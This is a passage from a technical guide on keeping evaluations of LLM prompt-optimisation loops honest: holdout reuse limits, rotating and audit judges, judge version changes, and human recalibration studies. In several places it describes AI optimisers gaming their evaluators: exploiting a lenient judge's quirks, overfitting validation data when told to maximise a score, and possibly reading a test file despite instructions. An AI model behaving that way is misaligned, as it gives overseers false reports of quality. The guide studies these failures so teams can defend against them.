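3. If the two pass rates differ by no more than the noisy threshold, it returns the development score. The optimiser learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score plus random noise and reduces the budget by one.
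5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The guarantee holds however the optimiser chooses its prompts. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true pass rate, as long as the number of prompts with misleading development scores stays below the budget. The total number of prompts can be very large, because a prompt whose development score is accurate uses none of the budget. In the simulation, Thresholdout with a 4-point threshold prevented the false 63% result. When the data contained some informative variables, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

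The proof requires far more data than a product team has. For a tolerance of 5 points over 50 prompts, with 95% confidence, it needs more than five million holdout cases, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their simulation used less strict ones. A more basic problem is that small sets often show gaps by chance. With 100 development cases and 400 holdout cases, a prompt that has not overfitted at all has about a 37% chance of showing a gap of more than 4 points, so chance gaps would soon use up the budget.

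### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder estimates only how good the best version so far is. It compares each new version's holdout score with the last score it released. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and releases it. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a released score of 80% and a margin of 2 points, prompts that score 75% and 81% both get "80%", while a prompt that scores 82.4% gets "82%". The optimiser therefore can't accumulate small lucky gains.

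The Ladder guarantees that, with high probability, the released score stays close to the true quality of the best version so far, whatever strategy the optimiser follows. The worst-case error grows roughly like the cube root of log(kn)/n. The guarantee does not cover versions that failed to beat the best.

Choosing the margin in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it from the data. A new version must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the case-by-case difference between them. If two prompts get different results on 40 of 400 cases, the required margin is about 1.6 points. They call this test a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated testing. On 4,000 secret labels, the test kept the bias from their attack small, while an ordinary leaderboard's bias grew quickly. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle,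 a competition site, and got almost the original ranking. That contest had little overfitting to prevent, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, went further and returned only one bit, which indicated whether a model beat the best so far. They gave this feedback to research agents built on Claude Opus that were training models on eight datasets. On all eight, the agents did as well as agents that saw full numerical scores, or slightly better. This suggests that withholding the exact score does little harm to an optimiser's results. But the validation sets had at least 5,000 cases and needed no LLM judge. With 400 cases, a single bit comparing two nearly equal prompts is mostly noise.

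### What the guarantees are worth on 400 cases

Apart from Thresholdout's, these guarantees rest on counting. If the feedback could have led the loop to any of M prompts, a limit that holds for all M also holds for the one it reached. With probability 1 − δ, the holdout score of every one of those prompts is within

√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

of its true pass rate. For a single prompt that nobody chose using the holdout, M is 1 and the margin is about 7 points on 400 cases at 95% confidence. The usual formula gives 4 points, but it relies on an approximation that the proofs avoid. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, apply the same counting to a system that tests every new model and returns pass or fail. After 50 such replies there are 2⁵⁰ possible histories, each of which could have led to a different prompt.

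| What the optimiser learns over 50 looks | Worst-case margin on 400 cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ±10 points |
| Whether each version is a new best, for up to seven improvements | ±8 at the first, ±17 at the seventh |
| Pass or fail for each version | ±22 points |
| The Ladder's released score | ±44 points |
| Thresholdout's answers | No useful limit |

These margins are all too wide to confirm a gain of 2 or even 5 points, and they shrink only with the square root of the number of cases. For 32 pass/fail looks at the test set with 99% reliability, Renggli and colleagues' basic method needs 5,358 cases to measure one model to within 5 points, and 21,984 to measure the difference between two models that precisely. Their refinements require fewer cases when two models give the same prediction on most of them, but two prompts rarely produce the same text.

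Reusing a test set usually causes less overfitting than the theoretical worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Bertran and colleagues suggest that this is because successful strategies tend to be simple enough to describe briefly, which leaves little room for details of the test set. A fresh agent that received only a 32-token description came close to the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Prompt loops may have less of this protection, because a long prompt can include instructions for particular questions. For a small test set, the theory's numerical guarantees are too weak to use, but its advice to report little, require a margin and count each use of the test set is still useful.

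### Rules for access and retirement

Someone who does not write prompts should keep the test cases. Renggli and colleagues separate an integration team, which supplies the test set, from a development team, which submits models. For the support assistant, this person could be the manager who oversees answer quality. Software should enforce the separation, since an LLM optimiser may not follow an instruction to ignore a file that it can open. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation data out of the agents' workspace and let the agents access it only through a scoring program. A support team must also protect its logs, because the assistant's answers reveal the test questions. For medical software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, the US Food and Drug Administration expects firewalls and audit trails to prevent developers from tuning the software to reused test data, according to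 a summary by DiMe, a digital-medicine society.

The holder should report one number and no failed cases. Wahi follows this rule in production. The program that runs the loop passes on the holdout pass rate, but the agents that write the changes never see the cases, the expected answers or the failures. A failed case shows an optimiser exactly what to patch, and after the patch it no longer represents unseen questions. To test the danger, Bertran and colleagues gave agents full access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on cases the agents had never seen. If a failure is serious enough that the developers must read it, the holder should move that case to the development set and replace it in the holdout.

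The team should decide how many times it will look at the holdout before the first look, and save those looks for release candidates. No source gives a number that suits every product, but in the earlier example, choosing the best of five equal prompts on 400 cases creates a false gain of about 2.3 points, and choosing the best of ten creates about 3.1. A team that cares about 3-point gains should probably stop at around five looks. The count must include looks by everyone who uses the set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases required by its guarantee for the Ladder rises in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Restarting an LLM optimiser with an empty memory does not reset the count, because earlier choices shaped the prompt it starts from.

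When the looks run out, the team retires the set. Renggli and colleagues' system then sends an alarm, requests new cases and releases the old ones to the developers, so the labelling work still has some use. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 evaluations reasonable for many users, assuming two seconds per label. Support answers take longer to read. If two people each label the same 400 answers at two minutes per answer, the work takes about 27 hours in total.

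### Why a release decision leaks information

Even if the holder keeps every score secret, the developers learn something from seeing which versions go live. Each go/no-go decision gives them one bit of information. If the holder rejects a version with shorter answers and approves one with longer answers, the next candidate will probably have long answers too, whether or not length was the reason. Renggli and colleagues offer a mode that avoids this by accepting every model and sending the test results to someone outside the development team, but a team can't use that mode to decide what to release.

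Developers learn less from a series of rejections than from a mixture of rejections and approvals. If the team retires the holdout as soon as one version passes, every reply before then is "no", so a loop with up to 32 attempts has only 32 possible candidates instead of 2³² possible histories. On 400 cases, this reduces the worst-case margin from 18 points to about 9.5, the same as if the developers had learned nothing from the replies. However, the team needs a new holdout after every successful release.

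A prompt can still be approved by luck even if the team then retires the set. If the pass mark is 84% and the team submits 32 prompts whose true scores are all 80%, the chance that at least one passes is slightly above 50%, assuming independent scores. The team should limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark as attempts accumulate. It should also report the released version's score on cases that played no part in the decision.

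### Adding cases without losing comparability

A new set of questions may be harder or easier than the old one, so a change in the score may not reflect a change in the assistant. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) suggests detecting changes in data by fixing one model and scoring it on a series of test sets. The same method can make scores from two holdouts comparable. If the assistant's original prompt scores 74% on the old set and 70% on the new one, the new questions are probably about 4 points harder. A candidate that scores 76% on the new set is then 6 points ahead of the original, rather than the 2 points found by comparing it with the original's score on the old set.

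The team must not have used the old set to choose the reference version. If the reference were the winner of the 50 equal prompts, its score would fall from 84.5% to 80% on an equally difficult new set, which would wrongly look 4.5 points harder. Even with a suitable reference, the estimated difference in difficulty between two sets of 400 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Reporting each version's lead over the reference on the same set is safer than joining absolute scores into one long trend, but it requires the team to keep the reference prompt and the model it runs on working.

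Replacing a quarter of the cases at a time makes the transition smoother, but the optimiser keeps whatever it has already learned about the remaining cases. Computerised exams face a similar problem and limit how often each question appears. *Gaming Without an Attacker* cites this practice, called item-exposure control, and explains that a test item stops measuring what it should once the system being optimised has been exposed to it. The holder of a product holdout can likewise count the looks each case has been part of and retire the case at a fixed limit.

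### A holdout is not an anchor

A holdout is defined by who has access to the cases, while an anchor is defined by what decides whether an answer is correct. A set can have either property without the other. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) froze a test set of real user prompts, but an LLM judge supplied the labels. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* scored its 500 new tasks with the same reward it used for the optimisation.

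In the earlier audit example, a new style of wrong answer raised the judge's pass rate by 4.6 points without any real improvement. If that style works equally well on new questions, a fresh holdout scored by the same judge will still include all 4.6 points, although it would remove the 4.5 points of luck in the 50-prompt example. An anchored development set can expose the judge's error, but the optimiser can write the known answers into the prompt. To catch both problems, the team needs anchored cases that stay hidden from the loop.

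The work required for each look at the holdout depends on the type of anchor. A script can often check a known delivery date or a list of required facts for every new version. Human labels don't carry over to new answers, so each look at 400 cases takes 800 readings if two people label every answer. This is another reason to save the holdout for release candidates.

### Stale cases and wrong labels

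A holdout can go out of date even if nobody has used it, so it needs an expiry date as well as a limit on how many times it is used. Suppose a quarter of customers now ask about a subscription plan that did not exist when the team collected the cases. If the assistant passes 84% of the older kinds of question and 60% of those about the plan, its true pass rate is 78%, but it still scores 84% on the holdout. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect this kind of change. The team can look for it by scoring the reference version on recent questions every few months.

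Secrecy also makes mistakes in the answer key harder to find, because fewer people read the cases. Scattered errors mostly lower every version's score by a similar amount, but errors with a common cause can reverse a ranking. Suppose 20 of the 400 expected answers give a 30-day refund limit that has since changed to 14 days. A prompt that states the correct limit will fail all 20 cases and lose 5 percentage points relative to one that repeats the old limit, so the release test may block a real improvement.

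Two people should check the expected answers before the holder seals the set. Later, the holder can review the cases that several good versions fail, along with a random sample of those they pass. Reviewing only the failures would correct mistakes that lower the score but miss those that raise it. After any correction, the holder should rescore every version still being compared, including the reference, and give the developers only the new totals.

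## The logic of rotating evaluators: which errors it can remove

If a judge makes the same error on every set of questions, a fresh holdout will not remove it, but a different judge can, provided it does not make the same error. Teams can use more than one judge in four main ways, which differ in cost and in what the optimiser can still exploit.

### Four arrangements

Suppose the support assistant's team has 100 development questions and a choice of five judges.

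In a panel, all five judges score every answer, and their verdicts are combined by a fixed rule, such as averaging, majority vote or unanimity. Evaluating each version of the assistant takes 500 judge calls.

With random assignment, a program draws one judge for each answer, so each version takes 100 calls. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a round-robin, which is a more even form of this. The program shuffles the questions, then assigns the judges in a repeating order, so that each judge scores 20 answers. Without the shuffle, a list sorted by topic could send all the refund questions to the same judge.

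With scheduled replacement, one judge scores everything until a set date or a set number of accepted changes, and then another takes over. Scoring each version takes 100 calls, and each handover takes perhaps 200 more to link the two judges' scores.

An audit judge scores only release candidates and takes no part in selection, while the usual judge scores every version. The optimiser never receives the audit result. This takes 100 calls per version and another 100 per audit. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a similar check. Llama 3.3 had both guided the optimisation and scored the final prompts, so judges from other model families re-scored stored answers from ten of the method's prompts and ten of a rival's. The method stayed ahead of the rival under every judge.

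The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost. According to *Who judges the judges?* (2026), the original LLM panel, proposed in 2024, used several small models and cost a seventh as much as one large judge.

### Shared errors and own errors

The benefit of extra judges depends on how much their mistakes overlap. A simple model splits a judge's score for one version of the assistant into three parts:

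score = quality + shared error + own error

The shared error is the same for every judge, perhaps because they all overrate long answers or all read the same faulty rubric. The own error belongs to one judge and is independent of the other judges' errors. Averaging m judges leaves the shared error untouched, so the variance of the total error is

V(shared) + V(own) / m

If both variances are 1, the total is 2 with one judge, 1.2 with five and 1.1 with ten. It can't fall below 1, however many judges are added.

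This limit can also be expressed in terms of correlation. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then m judges are equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Here ρ is 0.5, so five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) both use this formula. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models from different providers.

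Selection makes the shared error more important. Suppose the optimiser drafts ten prompts whose true quality also has a variance of 1, with every component following a bell curve, and the loop keeps the highest scorer. These are the average results for the winner, relative to a typical draft:

| | One judge | Average of five judges |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | +0.89 | +1.04 |
| Shared error | +0.89 | +1.04 |
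| Own error | +0.89 | +0.21 |

The panel picks a better prompt, and its score overstates the improvement by less. But the winning prompt's score also includes slightly more shared error than before, because with less random noise, the choice depends more on whatever all the panel's members overrate. Over many rounds, most of the remaining false gain is of a kind that no member of the panel can detect.

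The model also assumes the judges are equally good. If one judge's own error has a variance of 0.25 and two others have variances of 4, the error of their average score has a variance of 0.92, so the team would do better with the good judge alone. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel drawn from the five best small judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

Some shared error comes from the instructions rather than the models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared panels whose judges differed only in model with panels whose judges could also differ in prompt and rating scale. The more varied panels had lower bias at every size from two to five judges.

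### What random assignment changes

If every judge is equally likely to score an answer, the expected score is the average of all the judges' scores, which is also what an averaging panel reports. Suppose one of five judges gives 10 extra points to a version that apologises in every answer, and the others give none. Apologising then raises the expected score by 2 points, whether the judges rotate or score as a panel. If an edit must raise the score by at least 5 points to be accepted, this one would usually fail, but it would pass if that one judge did all the scoring.

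However, a prompt that exploited a similar quirk in each of the five judges would gain 10 points under both arrangements. The optimiser only has to keep the edits that raise the average, so it doesn't need a record of which judge scored which answer. A fixed set of judges in random order is still, in Wahi's terms, a fixed evaluator.

Assigning a judge at random can give an answer a different score than a majority vote would. An answer that one judge in three wrongly accepts gets a third of the credit on average under random assignment, but none from a majority panel.

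The two arrangements also differ in noise. Zhu and colleagues compare them at an equal budget of B judge calls for each of n questions, with K judges in total. A panel spends its calls on fewer answers, while the other methods generate a new answer for each call. Leaving out the variation between questions, which is the same for all three methods, the variance of the final score is:

| Method | Variance |
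|---|---|
| All K judges score each answer | (K × V(answer) + V(rest)) / nB |
| A random judge scores each answer | (V(answer) + V(judge) + V(rest)) / nB |
| The judges take turns in a round-robin | (V(answer) + V(rest)) / nB |

V(answer) measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in quality, V(judge) measures how much the judges differ in average strictness, and V(rest) is the remaining noise. The panel is noisier because it scores fewer answers, and random assignment is noisier because it may select too many lenient judges. The round-robin avoids both problems when every judge gets an equal number of calls.

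Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five models that also served as the judges. With five calls per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of repetitions. The figure was 33% for random assignment, 27% for all five judges on one answer, and 20% for the round-robin. On a mental-health benchmark, the single judge disagreed with the panel about the top model in 20% of repetitions, and the other three methods never did. The reference was the average of the same five judges, so these results show how well a method with fewer calls reproduces the panel's ranking. If all five judges shared a bias, the reference would treat it as quality.

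The program should also have the same judge score the current version's and the candidate's answers to each question, so that a judge's constant strictness cancels out of the comparison. If it reassigns judges for the candidate, the candidate may win because more of its answers went to lenient judges.

### When a change fools one judge in three

Suppose an edit makes the assistant promise refunds without checking the order. The answers get worse, but judge A scores them 15 points higher for their confident tone, while judges B and C each score them 6 points lower. The loop keeps any edit that raises the score.

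| Arrangement | What happens to the edit |
|---|---|
| Unanimous panel | Fails, because B and C reject it |
| Majority panel | Fails by two votes to one |
| Averaging panel | Passes, with an average gain of 1 point |
| Random judge for each answer | Passes slightly more often than not |
| One judge per round, in turn | Fails in B's and C's rounds, passes in A's |

When the judges take turns, the mistake lasts beyond A's round. The edited prompt becomes the current version, so B compares the next candidate with a prompt that already promises refunds. If both versions make the promise, it doesn't affect the comparison. B would reward a rewrite that removed the promise, but only if the optimiser proposed one.

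Rotating judges can be worse than keeping one if the optimiser resubmits rejected edits. Suppose 20% of bad edits fool all three judges, and each remaining bad edit has an independent one-in-eight chance of fooling any given judge. Each judge then accepts 30% of bad edits. A panel of all three accepts 20% if the vote must be unanimous and 23% if a majority is enough. But if the judges take turns and the optimiser resubmits each rejected edit until one judge accepts it or all three have rejected it, the loop accepts 46%, because an edit has to fool only one judge. Shared errors account for most of the unanimous panel's 20%. If each judge still accepted 30% of bad edits but their errors were fully independent, that panel would accept only about 3%.

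The remedy is to have the other two judges retest each edit that passes its first judge. They compare the prompts with and without the edit, and the loop undoes it if either judge prefers the old prompt. If this happens before the next round, the decisions are the same as those of a panel whose three judges must all agree, but they take fewer calls. Suppose the optimiser proposes 30 edits and 6 pass their first judge. On 100 questions, the panel needs 9,000 calls and retesting needs 4,200, provided that the team already has every judge's scores for the current version.

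Requiring unanimity also blocks good edits. If each of three judges independently approves a real improvement 80% of the time, all three approve it only 51% of the time, while a majority approves it 90% of the time. A team that mainly fears harmful changes may accept losing some good edits, but a majority rule is better for a team that needs faster progress.

Later judges should not receive earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) argues that a previous judge's score, kept as metadata, makes the next judgment less independent. In its test, judges saw the same answers with and without a low earlier score. The version with the score also included an attempt number, so any difference in the judgments can't be attributed to the score alone.

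### What an audit judge can detect

An audit judge can expose the selecting judge's own errors. Suppose the selecting judge scores a release candidate 12 points above the original prompt, of which 4 are real quality, 3 are error shared by both judges and 5 are the selecting judge's own error. On average, an audit judge's scores will show a gain of 7. The 5-point gap is a warning that the loop has exploited its judge, but the audit score still includes the 3 points of shared error, which only an anchor can reveal.

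A gap between the two judges can also arise because the audit judge makes errors or because a prompt is too narrow, even if it doesn't exploit a judge. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) optimised prompts for legal questions against a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Prompts optimised for the lenient judge transferred better to the strict judge than the strict judge's prompts did to the lenient one, apparently because the strict judge's feedback produced restrictive, case-specific instructions. The paper recommends optimising with lenient judges, but it tested only one judge of each kind, so some other difference between the two models may explain the result.

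Like a holdout, an audit judge loses its independence if the team keeps rejecting candidates until one satisfies it.

### Replacing a judge without breaking the trend

Suppose version 10 of the assistant scored 82% under the old judge and version 11 scores 76% under a new one. An acceptance rule that compares the two scores will reject version 11. Until the team rescores the current version with the new judge, a stricter judge will block good changes and a more lenient one will let bad changes through.

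Version pinning means fixing the exact judge model, prompt, rubric and settings, and recording them with every score. A model's name is often not enough, because some names are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays on a 1,000-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the essays 133 points lower, on average, than Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five version changes in the study shifted the scores, three down and two up.

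Pinning delays a replacement but can't always prevent it. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable partway through the study. Zhang and Yang (2026) also caution in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* that pinning a dated version on a provider's service does not freeze its weights. A team can freeze the weights by running an open-weight model itself.

When a team replaces its judge, a bridging set of stored outputs that both judges score links the two scales. Because both judges score the same outputs, any systematic difference in scores comes from the judges. The team should collect the old judge's scores while that judge is still available. Suppose the set contains 100 answers from version 1 and 100 from version 10. The table shows how many answers each judge accepts, with two possible results for the new judge.

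| Stored answers | Old judge | New judge, if it is uniformly stricter | New judge, if it disputes the recent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 70 | 61 | 68 |
| Version 10 | 82 | 73 | 66 |
| Total | 152 | 134 | 134 |

If the new judge is 9 points stricter on both versions, version 11's 76% corresponds to about 85% on the old scale, and the chart can continue with a gain of 3 points. This estimate is rough. If the judges disagree on 26 of the 200 answers, with the new judge stricter on 22 and more lenient on 4, the 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. The team can decide whether to accept version 11 without this conversion by comparing its 76% with version 10's 73%, both from the new judge.

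The average difference between the judges can still be 9 points when the new judge's scores show none of the 12-point improvement since version 1. In that case, either the loop exploited the old judge or the new judge fails to detect a real improvement. Adding 9 points to every new score would produce a smooth chart and hide the problem. People should label the answers on which the judges disagree before the team joins the two series. The bridging set should include recent answers as well as old ones, because old answers alone would not reveal this problem.

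When Zhang and Yang replaced judges of machine-learning research proposals with newer models from the same family, the scoring changed in several ways. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could convert its scores. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each.

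Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before a team starts using a new judge. The team should not use the judge if more than half its scores are identical or it barely separates good cases from flawed ones. If the old and new judges' rankings differ by more than either judge's own rankings vary between repeat runs, the team should rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, the team can adjust them. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the test needs more trials. When they applied it to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the result called for adjusting the scores. The adjustment helped, but the judges still disagreed at the cut-off on 19% of proposals, down from 33%.

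Human scores on the bridging set let the team adjust each judge to a common standard instead of to the previous judge. With 100 human-scored essays per version, Sunkavalli removed the false 133-point decline on average, and a single correction was off by no more than 13 points 95% of the time. Detecting a change takes fewer cases than correcting for it. Having both versions score the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

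If the set has human scores, the team can also use it for Li's check for silent changes in the judge. Repeating a standard significance test after every new result raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, so Li uses a test that stays valid however often the team checks the results.

### A new judge with an old rubric

Changing the judge does little by itself to fix calcification. If the rubric still gives a 30-day refund limit after the shop has changed it to 14 days, a new model that follows the rubric will reject the same correct answers as the old one. This is a shared error in the error model, so it affects a panel of five judges as much as a single judge.

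A new model may apply vaguer criteria differently, for example by rating an answer "helpful" only if it is more detailed. This changes the standard in practice, in a direction nobody chose, and a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. Zhang and Yang report that only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next clearly improved accuracy.

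Giving judges the same information does not make them agree either. Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of two judges identical facts about each proposal, and the gap between their scores barely changed. The facts came from a model and covered few of the flaws expert reviewers found, so better evidence might have had more effect.

Replacing the judge can still help people find an outdated rubric. The old and new judges disagree on 26 answers, few enough for people to read, and some will show that a criterion is vague or missing. As in a human audit, people should also read a random sample of the rest, because both judges may have rejected correct 14-day answers.

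## Experiments on human review and recalibrating the judge

Human labels can repair a judge only if an optimiser can use them to improve the judge's prompt and the labels are correct. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in small or artificial settings.

### Recalibrating a judge as the cases change

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop and colleagues gave an LLM judge streams of 500 turns from German and English e-commerce chats. The judge scored each turn from 1 to 5, and the loop then received the human score, an average of three annotations. They measured success by mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the human one. An LLM wrote the judge's first prompt from a description of the criteria, and that prompt, left unchanged, served as the baseline.

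An optimiser could revise the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using the feedback so far. The study compared five optimisers. Rubric synthesis has a stronger model write twelve scoring rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions, then picks the best one from among these and the current rubric. GEPA uses a model to analyse the judge's record and evolves a group of prompts, keeping those that do well on different subsets of cases. SIMBA adds one rule or changes the list of examples at each step. The last two leave the instructions alone and search for the best set of human-scored examples to include, one using simulated annealing and the other using TPE, a statistical search method.

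Kleinkop and colleagues first ran 23 versions and combinations of these on streams whose mix of scores stayed steady, using two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and an open-weight Gemma 4 model. Only two, both forms of rubric synthesis, were among the best trade-offs between error and token use for both judges. Using more tokens did not always help. With Gemma, the largest version of SIMBA used about 26 million tokens and did no better than the medium version, which used about 19 million.

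For the main test, they kept six configurations per judge and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214, midway between two scheduled rewrites. They used three types of stream, each with a different change and three samples. The table shows the median percentage reduction in the GPT judge's error with a rewritten prompt, compared with the untouched prompt, for medium-sized rubric synthesis and for a combination of GEPA and TPE. A negative figure means that the rewritten prompt was worse.

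| Stream type and method | Before the shift | Just after | After the next rewrite | Final stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low–First, rubric synthesis | 58 | −12 | 11 | 25 |
| Low–First, GEPA then TPE | 51 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| Split, rubric synthesis | 55 | −78 | −106 | 36 |
| Split, GEPA then TPE | 57 | 14 | 24 | 19 |
| Easy, rubric synthesis | 1 | 27 | 24 | 31 |
| Easy, GEPA then TPE | 22 | 26 | 24 | 41 |

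On the Low–First streams, rubric synthesis went from 58% better than the untouched prompt to 12% worse, then recovered to 25% better. Part of that fall occurred because the new mix happened to suit the untouched prompt. The rewritten prompt's error rose from 0.37 to 0.66, while the published figures imply that the untouched prompt's error fell from over 0.8 to about 0.6.

Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rubrics became specialised to the earlier feedback, though they did not establish this as the cause. A prompt can lower the judge's average error by favouring common scores, without making the judge better at telling good turns from bad ones. When the mix of scores changes, favouring the same scores increases the error.

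The Split streams are more worrying because the first rewrite after the shift made the judge worse. The optimiser's choice of cases may explain this. By default, it wrote new prompts using the turns since the last rewrite, but chose between them using the previous batch. At turn 265, that batch was turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. The study did not test this explanation, but an easy precaution after a known change would be to choose the judge's new prompt using labels collected since the change.

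By the final stretch, all twelve configurations again beat the untouched prompt, although most did not regain their earlier lead. With the GPT judge, GEPA combined with TPE was the steadiest on the two harder stream types. TPE alone was the weakest overall, so adding human-scored examples isn't a reliable fix by itself. With only three samples per stream type, the exact ranking of methods could easily change.

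### Recalibrating on a schedule or after errors

The shift came 51 turns before the next scheduled rewrite, so Kleinkop and colleagues also tried a trigger. It started a rewrite whenever the judge's average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6. They tested this only with the GPT judge on the Low–First streams. These are the median errors over the whole stream:

| When the optimiser ran | GEPA | Rubric synthesis |
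|---|---|---|
| On the schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Last 50 turns, threshold 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Last 50 turns, threshold 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Last 20 turns, threshold 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Last 20 turns, threshold 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The most sensitive trigger worked best for both methods, cutting error from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 for rubric synthesis. The gain for GEPA is uncertain because the paper's main results give 0.55, not 0.59, for the same scheduled method on the same stream type. For rubric synthesis, the least sensitive trigger was slightly worse than the schedule. All versions had similar error by the end of the stream, so the benefit of a good trigger was a shorter period of high error after the shift.

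The best trigger also ran the optimiser more often than the other three. It could have started up to 25 rewrites in 500 turns, compared with six on the schedule. The improvement may therefore come from reacting to errors or from rewriting more often. A fairer test of timing would give the schedule the same number of rewrites.

This experiment differs most from a real product in its feedback. Every turn came with an immediate human score, but Kleinkop and colleagues warn that feedback in deployed systems is sparse, late, noisy and disputed. The trigger relies most heavily on this feedback. If people label one answer in 20, a window of 20 labels covers 400 answers, nearly the length of the whole experiment. If they label in monthly batches, they find errors only once a month, and a trigger can't react faster than a monthly schedule.

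### People change their standard as they read

In *PromptOps*, the mix of cases changed while the human standard stayed the same, so the experiment tested judge drift but not calcification. The evidence on changing standards comes from observing people as they grade.

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging an LLM's outputs and writes several candidate checks for each, as code or as a judge prompt. The user marks outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. In their study, nine practitioners each had up to 40 minutes to build checks for a system that extracted the names of well-known entities from 100 tweets.

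Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants started by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. Under a rule against hashtags, one participant wanted the tool to drop all of "#Nike", while another wanted it to drop only the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second participant's grades.

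Adding a criterion for a newly discovered fault makes the standard more complete. Relaxing "all" to "most" might mean that the participants had realised what they really wanted, or that they had got used to what the model produced. If they had got used to it, the human standard is drifting towards the system it is supposed to check. The study can't show which happened. A team could get some idea by having people regrade a few old answers under the new criterion and explain each changed grade, since Shankar and colleagues expect new criteria to require regrading anyway.

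They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants adapted them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they find common mistakes, and to courts, where new cases raise new questions. If they are right, a rubric will need revision whenever the system starts to produce new kinds of answer, as an optimiser is meant to make it do.

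A separate test in the paper gives a rough idea of how much it helps to have a person choose the criteria. It compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic tool, on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. EvalGen used criteria chosen by a person and 16 graded outputs. Its four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both tools rejected 39% of the good ones. On 84 medical summaries, both caught 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed fewer checks. The researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, so the test probably overstates how well EvalGen works.

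### Growing the test set along with the prompt

If people discover their standard by reading outputs, a team can try collecting test cases while it revises the prompt. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) describes a system for this that generates inputs the current prompt is likely to handle badly. The user marks the wrong results and gives a reason. The system then produces similar cases for the user to label, suggests a revised prompt and compares it with the old one. All the labelled cases stay in the test set.

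Sixteen university students in South Korea each wrote two moderation prompts, one with this system and one with a plain editor, with up to ten minutes for each. After each task, the student labelled 20 real posts that had not been used in it, and the researchers compared those labels with the model's decisions. The average F1 score, which combines the share of problematic posts the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.69 with the system and 0.56 with the editor (p = 0.024). The students' test sets were also larger with the system, averaging 14.2 cases compared with 7.9, and 52% of the cases exposed a failure, compared with 27% with the editor.

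The plain editor also lacked the system's AI-written prompt suggestions, which may have contributed as much to the gain as the growing test set did. The students wrote their reference labels after the task, and by then the system might have helped them form a clearer and more consistent standard. That would be a benefit, but a different one from producing a prompt that captures a standard they already had.

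Lee and Kahng also simulated eight rounds of improvement with four artificial users whose policies never changed. Accuracy on held-out posts rose from 41% to 52% in the first round, reached 59% in the seventh and then levelled off. They point out that real users may keep adjusting their policies. A version that skipped the reasons and the similar cases gained much less in one round, reaching 43% compared with 50% for the full version. Asking reviewers why an answer is bad is probably worthwhile, since adding a sentence takes little effort once they have read the answer.

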